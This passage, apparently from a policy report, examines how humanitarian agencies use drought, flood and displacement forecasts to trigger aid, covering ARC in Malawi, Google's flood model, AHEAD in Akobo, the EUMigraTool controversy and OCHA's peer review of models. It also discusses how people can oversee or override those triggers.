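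Germany's objection has some merit. ARC had passed more than half of its $192 million in drought risk for that year to commercial reinsurers, who need to know when they will have to pay. If governments could reopen every refusal, reinsurers would probably charge more. But ARC could have agreed on a review procedure before the season, with a short deadline and limited grounds, such as a wrong crop assumption or missing rainfall data. It could also have kept a reserve to pay for droughts that the model clearly missed.

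In Malawi, the model wrongly withheld a payment, so people needed the power to start it. Human oversight is often described instead as the power to stop a machine.

### Refugee arrivals in Uganda

The World Bank links forecasting to money differently in Uganda. Its machine-learning model uses more than 90 variables, including conflict, food prices, climate data and the language of news and social media, to predict refugee arrivals four to six months ahead. The bank tested the model against UNHCR's daily records of arrivals from South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2014 and 2023.

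The model supports the Displacement Crisis Response Mechanism, which the bank calls the world's first financing mechanism for displacement risk. The mechanism pays to expand water supplies, health centres and classrooms where refugees arrive. The bank says the mechanism released funds in Uganda when arrivals had increased the pressure on services. The forecast gives officials time to prepare, but observed arrivals trigger the payments.

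A trigger based on observed arrivals cannot release funds for an influx that never happens, though the estimate of how long the pressure will last may still be wrong. Its main disadvantage is delay, because the children are already there when the funds arrive and building a classroom takes months. A forecast could safely trigger cheaper work earlier, such as choosing sites and signing contracts.

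The World Bank describes the model's accuracy as high but gives no error rate, comparison with a baseline forecast or payout figures. Before releasing money on the forecast alone, Uganda would need to know how often the model had predicted an influx that did not come.

### A retest of Google's flood forecasts

Agencies often obtain forecasts from outside suppliers, whose tests may not match the decision the agency has to make. Google's flood forecasting system provides free, real-time forecasts in more than 80 countries. In 2024, Google researchers reported that the system could reliably predict extreme river floods, including on rivers without gauges. Li, Razavi and colleagues retested that claim in *When are AI models ready for deployment?* (2026), using Google's published results and code.

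Both groups classified floods by return period. A ten-year flood is a flow reached on average once in ten years. Google's researchers had calculated the ten-year level separately for modelled and observed flows, and counted a hit if each crossed its own level within two days of the other. Li and colleagues used the observed level for both and required both flows to cross it on the same day. They also pooled the results from all 5,065 river basins and included larger floods, whereas the 2024 study had stopped at the ten-year level.

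| Flood size | Floods missed, Google's scoring | Floods missed, stricter scoring | False share of alarms, Google's scoring | False share of alarms, stricter scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 66% | 94% | 68% | 93% |
| 50-year | 79% | 95% | 79% | 98% |
| 100-year | 86% | 94% | 83% | 99% |

These figures are for same-day estimates, which are generally easier than forecasts for later days. The model still beat GloFAS, the European global flood system that Google used for comparison, but Li and colleagues argue that this is a weak standard because many countries have local models that do better than GloFAS. The results for the largest floods are less certain, since only about 260 of the basins had a 100-year flood in their records.

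The choice of scoring could change an agency's decision. If a family spends $30 after each alarm and saves $120 when a flood follows, at least 25% of alarms must be correct for the family to break even. For ten-year floods, 32% of alarms are correct under Google's scoring, so they are worth following, but only 7% are correct under the stricter scoring.

Neither method suits every use. An agency can compare the modelled flow with a modelled threshold, so a model that always underestimates the flow by a fifth can still give correct warnings if its threshold is also a fifth too low. The stricter scoring would count some of those useful warnings as misses. But engineers need the real water height to know whether a flood will top a wall.

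A two-day error in timing may be harmless if an agency is handing out cash over a week, but it could make an evacuation too late. When forecasts of five-year floods had to get the day right, the model's typical F1 score fell from about 0.42 to under 0.20. An agency should therefore decide how large a timing error its action can tolerate and score the forecasts accordingly. Forecasts also need to be tested on the larger floods that agencies act on. According to Li and colleagues, a flood protocol in Zambia uses a 20-year threshold, but Google's tests had stopped at 10-year floods.

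Google's researchers published a reply in 2026. Machefer and colleagues cite the dispute as an example of what happens when early-warning systems lack continuous oversight and expert input.

The retest also covered an older version of the model. Google now runs a second version. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026), whose authors all work at Google, compares the two versions on more than 1,200 basins. Where the model had trained on a river's own gauge data, the second version's forecasts six days ahead were about as good as the first version's same-day estimates. A statistical test found no significant difference between them, which is weaker than showing that they were equal. Elsewhere the gain was one day.

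Cohen and colleagues scored how closely the model followed daily river flow, and most days have no flood. They found that adding AI weather forecasts improved the timing of rises and falls but made the predicted flow vary less, so the model could underestimate the peaks that set off a trigger. The second version is better overall, but an agency that uses it for a trigger still needs to see it tested on floods.

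### Why triggers are automatic

Automatic triggers can fail in many ways, but agencies adopted them largely because letting experienced staff decide each time had failed too.

In Somalia, FEWS NET and UN food security analysts began warning of a worsening crisis in the second half of 2010. Donors did not greatly increase funding until the UN declared a famine in July 2011. Checchi and Robinson (2013), in a mortality study for the UN and FEWS NET, estimated that there were about 258,000 excess deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, about half of them among children under five.

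Some of the delay had little to do with doubts about the forecast. The armed group al-Shabaab barred many agencies from the areas it controlled, and US counter-terrorism law made others afraid of prosecution if aid reached the group. A trigger would not have removed either obstacle. But officials also had reasons to wait for more certainty. Money spent on a famine that does not happen can look like waste, while few people hold an individual official responsible for a late decision. This is the problem in the cost-loss table, where the person choosing does not bear most of the harm from misses.

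Donors who agree on a trigger commit themselves before they know which year will be expensive. An unrestricted veto would let them withdraw that commitment when it matters most. But oversight rules in other fields, such as Canada's directive and the FDA's exemption for medical software, often require human judgment.

### Three ways to let people intervene

A free veto lets a senior official cancel an action for any reason. This works well against errors nobody foresaw, such as a model based on the wrong variety of maize. But it brings back the delays that triggers were meant to prevent, and outsiders cannot tell whether the official doubted the forecast, wanted to save money or gave in to political pressure.

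A narrow stop mechanism lets named people halt an action only on grounds agreed in advance. These might include a faulty data feed, fighting on the delivery route or evidence that an armed group has obtained a list of recipients. General doubt about the forecast would not be enough. However, a fixed list of grounds cannot include every danger. The action goes ahead unless someone uses the mechanism within a fixed time, perhaps 24 hours, so doing nothing cannot cause a delay. Some schemes have no stop mechanism at all, as was the case in a displacement pilot in Burkina Faso.

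The third arrangement allows a wider range of overrides but requires the person to record a reason at the time. It can also let staff release money when a trigger should have activated but didn't. Reviewers can later compare the reasons with what happened. But staff may write the same vague sentence every time, or follow a bad forecast because overriding it takes effort and exposes them to blame.

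The cost-loss rule can also show whether stopping an action is worthwhile. With the earlier figures, each stop saves $30 but loses $120 if the drought occurs. Stopping therefore saves money on average only if the forecast is wrong in more than three-quarters of the cases where staff intervene.

The moderate trigger led to 22 actions, 14 of them before a real drought. If staff stopped half of the 22 actions at random, the total cost would rise from $1,380 to $1,890. If they stopped six of the eight false alarms and only one correct alarm, it would fall to $1,290. Human oversight can therefore raise or lower the total cost, depending on whether staff can tell the false alarms from the correct ones.

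Records of stopped actions can also help evaluators tell false alarms from averted crises, because aid that was never sent cannot have affected the outcome. Staff stop the alarms they distrust, so these cases are not a random sample, but they offer one of the few direct checks on both the forecast and the person who overruled it.

A sensible arrangement would let a person stop an action only in narrow circumstances, with the reasons recorded, and would add a quick review when a trigger fails to fire. Malawi's experience suggests that the review is as important as the power to stop.

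### How well people use a model's advice

The best recent evidence from forecasting favours experts who work closely with a model. Eos' *Keeping Humans in the Loop Improves Flood Forecasting* describes a 2026 study by Tran and colleagues. The study compared machine-learning models with forecasts from a US government centre for California and Nevada, where professional forecasters adjust the results of traditional river models. Across 50 locations from 2012 to 2022, the centre generally predicted river flow and flood peaks better, especially further ahead, though machine learning could do better at very short range.

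Eos contrasts these forecasters "in the loop" with people "over the loop", who supervise an automatic forecast and intervene only if necessary. A stop mechanism puts aid staff over the loop. They would step in rarely and get little practice, whereas flood forecasters routinely adjust forecasts and soon see the results. The comparison also involved different models, so it does not show how much of the centre's advantage came from its staff.

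People can follow bad advice even when they have the skill to reject it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the right assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Having a trained person approve each action may therefore catch fewer errors than expected.

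Overriding too readily can be just as harmful. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied US judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. This difference would not show in an average, so an agency should keep a separate record for each person or team that can stop an action.

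Staff can sometimes detect a faulty score without being told about the fault. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a Pennsylvania county's child-protection tool, which had shown call screeners some incorrect risk scores because of a technical error. The screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about each family, which helped them notice when a score did not fit.

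Consistent with these findings, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better.

None of these studies tested aid workers deciding whether to stop an anticipatory payment, but they do suggest which reasons for stopping one are likely to help. Local staff may know that a bridge is closed, a rain gauge is broken or farmers have changed crops. They have less reason to trust a general feeling that this year's rains will be better than forecast.

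### Testing the decision as well as the forecast

An accurate forecast helps people only if the trigger fires, the money arrives in time, and the aid does more good than the same aid given later.

Oxford Policy Management (2025) found in an independent evaluation that governments' plans for using ARC payouts were generally good but often lacked detail on who should receive aid. It also found that many plans did not aim to deliver aid any earlier than a conventional response. Under those plans, even a perfect drought model would not get aid to families sooner.

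Malawi received another ARC payout on 25 July 2025, after drought in the 2024/25 season. Only $311,037 of the $3,376,783 came from an anticipatory policy, according to African Risk Capacity's *Malawi Payout July 2025* (2025). The other nine-tenths came from traditional insurance.

Studies of cash paid before floods have given encouraging results. In July 2020, WFP sent 4,500 taka, about $53, to more than 23,000 households in Bangladesh as a forecast flood approached. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2021) found in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* that these households were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that received no payment. This shows that the cash helped, but not that paying it early was better than paying it later.

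Balana and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial in north-east Nigeria that gave some households cash before the 2022 floods and others cash afterwards. Households paid early took more precautions against flooding, and cash paid after a flood comes too late for that.

Trials should also follow people who receive money before a flood that never comes, because some of that money still does good. Suppose the $30 is a cash payment that does a poor family $18 worth of good even in a dry year. The net cost of a false alarm is then $12, and the threshold falls from 25% to (30 − 18) ÷ (120 − 18), or about 12%.

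Other actions need a higher threshold because a false alarm does harm. If an unnecessary evacuation costs the agency $30 per family and the family another $10 in lost income, the threshold is (30 + 10) ÷ (120 + 10), or about 31%. The same forecast of a 20% chance of a flood would justify the cash but not the evacuation. An evaluator who scored only the forecast would miss this difference.

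## How can forecasts shape protection decisions and put people at risk?

Humanitarian agencies use displacement forecasts to decide which communities to assess, warn and supply first, even though the forecasts don't identify individuals. Armies, local officials and border agencies can use the same forecasts for their own purposes.

Ethics reviews often overlook the risks forecasts pose to whole communities because they concentrate on personal data. In October 2019, 67 people from 35 organisations met in Berlin to discuss displacement forecasts. According to the German Federal Foreign Office and IOM's *Workshop Report on Forecasting Human Mobility in Contexts of Crises*, participants observed that discussions of ethics often dealt with data protection law rather than avoiding harm, and that the ethics sections of some funding applications had the same gap. Leaving out names makes individuals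 harder to trace, but a forecast for a district can still put a village there at risk because everyone knows where the village is.

### How a forecast reaches people

Forecasts affect where staff go. When AHEAD predicts a large increase in displacement, Kjærum and Madsen suggest that agencies assess needs in the places people may flee from and identify the most vulnerable households. Staff can also help people get identity documents, because those who flee without papers often struggle to access services or return home.

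Agencies can also use forecasts to decide which roads to supply with food, water, clinics and phone connections. *Demystifying anticipatory action for displacement* (Easton-Calabria, Huhn and Campo, 2025) describes a Honduran Red Cross protocol of this kind, which relies on a forecast reached by consensus. Once the protocol is active, staff provide health care from buses along the likely routes. The Danish Refugee Council is taking a similar approach for people who cross from South Sudan into Uganda, according to the Anticipation Hub. Anyone who takes a different road will probably miss the aid.

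Forecasts also help determine which towns prepare for displaced people to arrive. In 2024, the Danish Refugee Council forecast a large influx into Dédougou, in Burkina Faso. The council and local alert committees told residents to expect new arrivals, stored household goods, identified housing sites and drafted plans for water and sanitation. WFP cites data from the council's pilot in Burkina Faso showing that the average response time fell from 80 days to 40.

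### Akobo, South Sudan

Akobo is a town on South Sudan's border with Ethiopia. Two ethnic groups in the area, the Lou Nuer and the Murle, have fought repeatedly, and cattle raids and abductions of women and children have led to revenge killings. A peace dialogue stopped the violence for about a year, but fighting resumed in late 2022. That December, clashes killed 56 people in four days.

The Danish Refugee Council drew up a plan with local peace committees to act before the next wave of displacement. It combined AHEAD's forecasts with warning signs that the committees knew from experience:

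| Signal | Planned action |
|---|---|
| AHEAD forecasts 1,000 more displaced people | Staff assess needs, record current conditions and identify people to help |
| People feel unsafe on the edge of town, or families there start moving into the centre | Peace committees from the different communities start talks |
| The talks fail, raids, abductions and killings increase, and young people disappear from the markets as they mobilise | The committees step up the talks, while staff warn communities, inform other agencies and bring in relief supplies |

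Under this plan, a forecast alone could be enough reason to send staff to Akobo, but only signals from residents could lead to a warning. Kjærum and Madsen reserve the more expensive and riskier steps, such as stocking supplies and issuing warnings, for when the forecast and the local signals agree.

In mid-May 2024, AHEAD forecast that 1,500 people would have to flee over the next three months, according to the Danish Refugee Council's *Anticipatory Action for conflict-induced displacement in South Sudan* (2025). Violent incidents, restrictions on movement and the recruitment of children into armed groups had also risen. The council funded talks between the communities, as well as activities to improve their relations. In its account for the Anticipation Hub, the council credits this work with reducing violence, averting displacement and helping displaced people return. It estimates savings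 of up to €6.60 for every euro spent, and up to €600,000 in total.

These results are hard to verify. ACLED's *Helping the Danish Refugee Council anticipate and prevent forced displacement* puts the number of people who avoided displacement at 2,800, nearly twice the number AHEAD had forecast. ACLED supplies conflict data for the model, so it has an interest in the result. The two figures may also measure different things, since AHEAD forecasts the change in the total number of displaced people, while the 2,800 could include people who would have fled and returned within the period. Nobody can observe how many people would have fled without the talks, and the savings estimate depends on that number too.

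Other peace efforts were under way, including a Lou Nuer–Murle peace process in April, a month before the forecast reached the trigger. Its *Communique* (2024) noted that better communication and early warning between the communities had already made some attacks less severe. *Lessons learned* (Easton-Calabria, 2024) evaluated the South Sudan and Burkina Faso pilots using qualitative research. Interviews can show whether residents thought the talks helped, but they cannot separate the effect of these talks from that of the wider peace process.

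Two years later, on 6 March 2026, South Sudan's army gave people in Akobo 72 hours to leave ahead of planned military operations, which the plan could do little about. The order also covered UN agencies and charities (South Sudan Humanitarian Country Team, 2026). More than 200,000 people reportedly fled between 7 and 9 March, and looters ransacked the area's only working hospital, according to the Norwegian Refugee Council's *South Sudan Humanitarian Situation Report* (2026). By May, at least 100,000 people had crossed into Ethiopia (International Rescue Committee, 2026).

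The 2024 plan relied on peace committees to calm a dispute between neighbours, and on aid staff to take the later steps. The committees had no comparable influence over a national army, and the aid staff had left. Kjærum and Madsen suggest sharing forecasts with local authorities so that they can act early, but acknowledge that this is a problem where the authorities are party to the conflict. In Akobo in 2026, the state's army ordered people out.

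### How a forecast of violence could do harm

Kjærum and Madsen describe several ways a forecast could hurt the people it is meant to protect. The most serious is that a party to the conflict might use it to strike first. If AHEAD forecasts a surge of displacement in one group's home district, the group's leaders may conclude that their rivals are about to attack, and attack them first. Kjærum and Madsen give no example of this happening, and it would be hard to detect afterwards. If the fighting drove people out of the district, an evaluator would score the forecast as correct, even though it had helped cause the violence.

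Local authorities may object to a forecast because it implies that they will fail to keep civilians safe. They may also suspect the agency of encouraging people to leave. Agencies often need official permission to work in an area, so residents could lose the aid they already receive because of a dispute over a forecast. Participants in the Berlin workshop worried that data science could undermine agencies' access and local acceptance.

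A false alarm could lead families to flee or sell their belongings unnecessarily. In a 2025 study of eight conflict-affected countries, the Danish Refugee Council found that households moved relatives and property, or left early, when they recognised signs of danger. Those without savings or support sometimes sold assets, went into debt or ate less. These families were responding to local signs, not to AHEAD, so the study does not show that a model's false alarm has caused such losses. But a warning from an aid agency could plausibly have the same effect, and if the attack does not happen, a family that sold its cattle cheaply may be unable to buy them back.

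A forecast can also make people feel too safe. Participants at the Berlin workshop raised this concern about people who misunderstand a model's results. For example, residents might feel reassured because their district isn't on a list of high-risk areas, even though AHEAD makes its largest errors where displacement rises fastest.

Easton-Calabria and colleagues acknowledge that agencies planning aid for people on the move may also appear to accept their displacement. If an agency has already placed supplies along the roads and prepared a site for arrivals, a government or armed group could use those preparations to argue that civilians will be looked after if they leave. It might then face less pressure to let them stay. Easton-Calabria and colleagues do not report a case in which this happened.

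Models can also affect how agencies see displaced people as a group. One model discussed in Berlin used the presence of internally displaced people as a predictor of conflict. This may improve a forecast, since displaced people often live near fighting, but an official could wrongly conclude that they cause the fighting. The official might then treat new arrivals as a security threat, even though the data don't identify any of them.

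### Places without enough data

People can also lose protection because nobody has collected enough data about them. The Danish Refugee Council had too few protection interviews in South Sudan to repeat its Sahel analysis there. In Akobo, it could ask the peace committees instead. In a district with neither monitors nor a committee, nobody could confirm the forecast, so a plan like Akobo's would stop at the first assessment. Because war often keeps monitors away, requiring local confirmation can exclude some of the most dangerous places.

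Participants at an event in Berlin warned that regions without good models could lose aid if donors made modelling a condition for funding. Most of the projects presented there focused on Africa. One research group had found that its models largely worked across African countries but did not transfer to countries elsewhere.

South Sudan's 2022 floods show how an agency can act despite missing data. The Feinstein International Center (2023) at Tufts University studied a UN pilot in Unity State and found that flooding and conflict cut off parts of the country at certain times of year, leaving agencies without information on needs there. A camp for displaced people at Bentiu was at risk of flooding. OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, judged another shock highly likely and used a simpler approach than usual to release money early. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's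 *Lessons from the 2022 South Sudan floods on acting ahead*, the UN's central emergency fund provided $15 million in May 2022, and a fund for South Sudan added $4 million. Easton-Calabria and colleagues credit the work at Bentiu with keeping the camp from flooding. If OCHA had waited for complete data, the money might have come too late.

### The EUMigraTool

States can use forecasts of arrivals to prepare shelter for asylum seekers or to keep them out. This was the main dispute over ITFLOWS, a research project that ran from 2020 to 2023 with about €5 million from the EU. The project built a forecasting tool called the EUMigraTool for charities and local authorities that receive migrants.

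In *Developing AI predictive migration tools to enhance humanitarian support*, Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos (2024) describe a migration forecasting tool they helped to develop. Its short-term model predicts how many people from a given country will apply for asylum in a given EU country over the next month, by age and sex. In their example, the tool predicts that 100 to 150 asylum seekers will arrive in Italy from Mali and that 60% will be women, so charities in Italy prepare suitable accommodation and supplies. Other parts of the tool forecast movements three to five months ahead and estimate the risk of tension between migrants and residents.

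For the monthly forecast, a program collects news headlines, translates them into English and calculates the share about each topic. A neural network then combines these shares with past asylum figures to predict a range that should contain the true number 90% of the time. The forecasting models use no personal data.

Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos report accuracy of "up to 80%", which is the best result, not the usual one. They tested the model on past data for seven countries of origin and eight European destinations, but report no comparison with a baseline forecast. The model did well on the busiest routes, but on routes with very few people its results were either extremely good or extremely bad. Charities on those routes therefore had the least reason to rely on it. Some of the charities that tested the tool also wanted figures for unaccompanied children, who need special arrangements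 but were not shown separately in the forecasts.

### Warnings about the EUMigraTool

In 2022 the investigative news outlet Disclose obtained two internal ITFLOWS reports from 2021. Disclose's *Predicting migration flows with artificial intelligence* (2022) attributes them to members of the project's ethics board. The reports warned that EU governments might use the tool's data to create "ghettos of migrants" or to identify and punish people for irregularities. They also warned that telling residents to expect arrivals could increase hostility towards migrants. ITFLOWS replied that the documents were drafts, not the final versions approved by the European Commission. Neither report described misuse that had already happened.

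Some of the project's own advisers were dissatisfied. Alexandra Xanthaki, a member of the ethics board, complained at a meeting in September 2021 that the technical team seemed to be ignoring six months of work on human rights. Alexander Kjærum of the Danish Refugee Council, who sat on the project's board of users, told Disclose that governments might use the information to "throw up more barbed wire".

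Disclose was also concerned about Frontex, the EU's border agency, which others have accused of illegal expulsions. Frontex supplied data to ITFLOWS and followed its development closely. In 2021 it named ITFLOWS among the EU research projects with the most operational and innovative potential. The Italian Red Cross, which took part in the project, responded that the grant agreement named Frontex as a source of open data, not as a user.

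Later in 2022, civil society organisations and academics asked ITFLOWS to withdraw the tool. Their open letter appears in Statewatch's *Using AI tools to predict migration flows*. The signatories accepted that the tool was meant for charities and municipalities but did not believe the safeguards would stop governments from using it to block border crossings. They also argued that the EU treats migrants badly because it criminalises migration, and that better information would not change this. Access Now, the digital rights group that coordinated the letter, holds that predictive AI has "no place in migration within and around the EU".

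The charities that tested the tool were more positive. They expected forecasts to help them allocate limited staff and money, or ask donors to change a budget before people arrived. Some said a month was too short to do much, though others could arrange interpreters and legal advice in that time. Their answers support the case for humanitarian use but do not address the objection that a government could use the same forecast differently.

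In August 2022, the project's independent ethics board warned that a wrong output could do significant harm even if the person using it had no malicious intent (Mitrou, Fee and Poblet, 2022, *GEN-Requirement No.6*). For example, a charity might prepare rooms for women and then receive mostly unaccompanied boys. The board considered a disclaimer insufficient to deal with the tool's limitations, and asked for an auditing plan and guidelines on how users could avoid and report bias.

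### What became of the tool

ITFLOWS had several layers of oversight from the start. *Report on the ITFLOWS Regulatory Model* (Teodoro, Guillén and Casanovas, 2021) describes internal monitoring of ethics, human rights, data protection and gender, along with outside advisers. The developers later restricted the tool to humanitarian organisations and excluded policymakers. However, they published reports on the main trends every six months, partly for policymakers.

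The boundary between humanitarian and government use was less clear elsewhere in the project. The EU's project summary on CORDIS, *IT tools and methods for managing migration FLOWS*, lists municipalities as intended users and mentions allocating resources "at the EU borders". The Italian Red Cross told Disclose that Italian authorities would use information from the project's interviews with migrants to analyse migration routes.

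Seventeen charities helped design and test the EUMigraTool, but by 2024 its developers had put it on hold. They had tried to merge it with Foresight, but the Danish Refugee Council lacked the capacity to take it on, and they ruled out most other partners because governments owned those partners' tools. Disclose and the open letter warned that states might use the EUMigraTool against migrants, but neither identified a state that had done so.

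Governments would still have had forecasts if the EUMigraTool had been kept from them. Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos list forecasting by Frontex, the Belgian federal police and the governments of Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, among others. The Swedish Migration Agency forecasts arrivals from one day to six months ahead. AlgorithmWatch's *ITFLOWS* names two other EU-funded projects with similar aims, FUME and HumMingBird. The EUMigraTool might therefore have added little to what states could already do. But this does not answer the signatories' concern that a project with charities among its partners would make migration forecasting more acceptable.

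### Safeguards and their limits

Developers can restrict who sees a forecast, as the EUMigraTool's developers did. This would be harder with AHEAD because Kjærum and Madsen have published the code and data for their tests, and WFP has a dashboard of displacement trends for the next three months. An armed group with a capable analyst could probably use either. But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from testing a model and residents from challenging it. The EUMigraTool's developers kept its code and detailed outputs private to protect intellectual property, which made independent checks difficult.

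A less detailed forecast is another option. A national total is of little use to a commander choosing which village to attack, but it is also of little use to an agency choosing where to send a clinic. The Berlin workshop recognised this trade-off but found no general solution. AHEAD's districts and the 55-kilometre cells in UNHCR's African model may be small enough to identify one community's home area. For arrivals in Europe, national totals offer little protection, because a government deciding whether to tighten its border may need only the total.

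Confirmation by residents, as in Akobo, can catch false alarms and gives people some control over what happens next. However, peace committee members belong to the communities in conflict, and telling them about a forecast may reveal to those communities that the agency expects an attack. Staff can avoid this by asking only about present conditions, such as whether people feel safe collecting firewood. The committee would then influence the decision without knowing the forecast.

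### The cost of withholding a warning

Withholding a forecast can also put people at risk. When the Rohingya began fleeing to Bangladesh in August 2017, UNHCR had to import emergency supplies and send in specialists after people had started arriving. An evaluation of UNICEF's response found that further arrivals had been predictable from the Rohingya's history, yet UNICEF's strategy from that March contained no contingency plan for them. The case shows the risk of failing to prepare when there are already reasons to expect people to flee. It isn't evidence that a model would have helped, because the Foresight model would also have missed the crisis.

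An agency can often act on a forecast without announcing it. Most families who fled Akobo in March 2026 left without their belongings and needed blankets, cooking utensils and mosquito nets. Supplies stored in advance on the Ethiopian side of the border could have helped those who crossed, without any public warning in Akobo.

But quiet preparation does not help people who would use a warning to leave earlier, choose a safer road or move an elderly relative. Communities already watch for signs of danger, and if an agency withholds its forecast, they have to decide without information the agency has. The Berlin workshop proposed as a rule of thumb that the people hardest hit by a risk should have the most say in decisions about it. An agency could apply this while planning, before it has a forecast to keep secret, by asking residents how certain it should be before it warns them.

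## What has independent review of humanitarian models found?

ITFLOWS's ethics boards covered only that project. The main scheme for reviewing forecasting tools from many organisations is the Peer Review Framework, which OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data has run since 2019. Its reviewers have found serious gaps in triggers that control millions of dollars, including OCHA's own triggers. But they can only recommend changes, which the organisation that submits a model is free to ignore.

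### How a review works

At a workshop in April 2019, the Centre's partners asked for a way to check the quality of predictive models. The Centre gave the task to Dani Poole, a population health researcher on a two-month fellowship, who interviewed more than 20 experts and drafted a procedure. Poole's *From Analytics to Action* explains that humanitarian agencies had no common standard for judging models, and that developers might not consider how a miss or false alarm would affect people.

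The Centre for Humanitarian Data's draft *A Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics in Humanitarian Response* (2019) had three steps. First, the Centre would check whether a model was ready for review. Three experts would then assess its technical quality, its ethics, and whether an agency could act on its output. Finally, a moderator from the Centre would bring the reviewers together and write up their findings.

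After trying the draft on models from the Netherlands Red Cross and the Danish Refugee Council, the Centre decided that it concentrated too much on technical documents and could overlook what mattered to decision-makers. The 2020 version has five steps:

1. The organisation submits a model card, a short standard document stating the model's purpose, data, performance and limits.
2. A technical reviewer lists the model's strengths and weaknesses and recommends improvements.
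3. The organisation submits an implementation plan, which explains what it will do with the forecasts.
4. An ethical reviewer considers who could be harmed, and how.
5. The Centre issues a final report.

The Centre updated the framework again in May 2021, but the reviews it published in 2022 and 2023 use the same four documents and a final report. These reviews took much longer than the one to two months estimated in the 2019 draft. The reviews of drought triggers in Burkina Faso and Niger each lasted about eight months.

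### The ethical matrix

The ethical reviewer works with a table called an ethical matrix, which the Centre adapted from the work of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. Each row is a group with a stake in the model, such as the affected population, the donor or the host government. Each column is a concern, such as misses, false alarms, bias or gaming, which means manipulating the data or the rules to get a desired result. The reviewer colours each cell to show whether the consequences are good, worrisome or bad. Part of a matrix for an invented drought trigger might look like this:

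| | False alarm | Miss | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected population | Good: families receive cash they can use anyway | Bad: aid arrives after they have sold their animals | Bad: money goes to better-connected districts |
| Donor | Worrisome: money is spent without a drought | Worrisome: a late response costs more | Bad: money goes where need is lower |
| Host government | Worrisome: people trust the next warning less | Bad: the public blames officials | Worrisome: officials may be tempted to alter crop reports |

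The matrix makes it harder to treat an error as equally bad for everyone, but it does not settle whose losses should count for more, so someone still has to choose the threshold. Under the 2019 procedure, the reviewer completes the matrix with the organisation that submitted the model. The matrix has a row for the affected population, but the procedure does not require anyone to consult them when filling it in.

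Later guidance gave reviewers more to look for. In *A framework for the responsible use of predictive analytics*, Poirier mentions a list of 17 potential ethical issues and describes the framework as offering "advisory support".

### Foresight

In July 2020, UNHCR's innovation team reviewed Foresight, the Danish Refugee Council's model of national displacement. The team had relevant experience because UNHCR had built its own displacement model for Somalia. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Model Evaluation Matrix* (2020) records the team's conclusion that Foresight could support strategic planning at national level and above, but not targeted aid or real-time decisions. The model worked mainly for long-running crises with good data and did not capture sudden displacement.

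The developers had already acknowledged most of these limits. The *Model Card* (2020) stated that Foresight did not predict where in a country people would flee, partly for ethical reasons. The developers and reviewers disagreed more about whether the model was ready. The developers thought it needed only minor work before use in Afghanistan and Myanmar. The reviewers wanted tests in more countries, guidance on what to do when a projection was wrong, and evidence that the model added something to a specific decision.

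The reviewers also told the developers to compare Foresight with a simple linear model, to show what its extra complexity achieved. The model card gave some reason for concern, because a forecast of no change did about as well as Foresight in Afghanistan, although it had about twice Foresight's error in Myanmar one year ahead. The reviewers nevertheless counted the Afghan results among the model's strengths.

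Foresight never reached the ethical review. The Centre considered the model exploratory, because nobody had yet defined what agencies would do with its forecasts, and postponed the remaining steps until the model was ready for use. The Danish Refugee Council was still publishing Foresight's forecasts in April 2026, but the Centre does not appear to have published an ethical review of the model. Waiting for a defined use is a weakness in the rule, since a model can influence planning for years without anyone tying it to a particular action.

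### Burkina Faso

OCHA's drought trigger in Burkina Faso used a seasonal rainfall forecast from the International Research Institute for Climate and Society at Columbia University. The trigger would activate if below-average rain was likely enough over a large enough area. The Centre's predictive analytics team built the trigger, and under the 2019 draft the same team supplied the moderators for reviews.

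According to OCHA's *Model Report* (2022), the technical reviewer, from the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre, found the model simple and easy to extend. But the reviewer also found that the hindcast was limited and that OCHA had not made clear why the forecast dry area had to cover at least 10% of the region. The reviewer recommended checking the trigger against a second forecast and considering other signs of drought, such as dry spells.

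The ethical reviewer found larger gaps:

- OCHA had not analysed the scheme's potential harms and benefits.
- The plan made little mention of communities, local organisations or authorities helping to design the scheme.
- It had no stop mechanism.
- It did not explain why the scheme left out the Est region, which was at high risk on several measures.
- It did not justify relying on rainfall alone, although conflict, food prices and supply problems also cause hunger.
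- It did not show that $15 million would do more good here than in the country's severely underfunded humanitarian response plan.

Yet the final report also describes the trigger as "ready to be piloted". That judgment comes from the technical review of July 2022. OCHA did not complete the implementation plan until October, and the ethical reviewer finished in November. The final report includes both reviews but no decision on whether the ethical gaps should delay the pilot.

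An agency needs a harm-benefit analysis before it exposes people to a risk. This applies to pilots too, though piloting an imperfect trigger can be reasonable because some problems show up only in use. Since 2019, the Centre's own template had included a question about whether a model came with such an analysis.

### Niger

OCHA also coordinated a drought scheme in Niger, where the rainy season runs from July to September. The scheme's trigger combined rainfall forecasts with the Standardized Precipitation Index, which is calculated from rain that has already fallen. The UN's central emergency fund, CERF, could release money from six months before the season until one month into it.

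The technical reviewer, from University College London, considered the measure of observed rain a strength, but the forecasts were less reliable. The *Model Report* (2023) from the Anticipatory Action Working Group, Niger, states that they correlated only weakly with observed rainfall in the Maradi and Niamey regions. In the north, the correlation was low or negative. Where it was negative, forecasts of wetter conditions tended to coincide with drier conditions. The reviewer suggested tailoring the model to individual areas and testing its forecasts against the observed index.

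The ethical reviewer judged a miss worse than a false alarm, because OCHA had chosen activities that would help people even without a drought. But false alarms could still drive away the scheme's donors. For both errors, the reviewer recommended continually comparing the model's output with observed rainfall.

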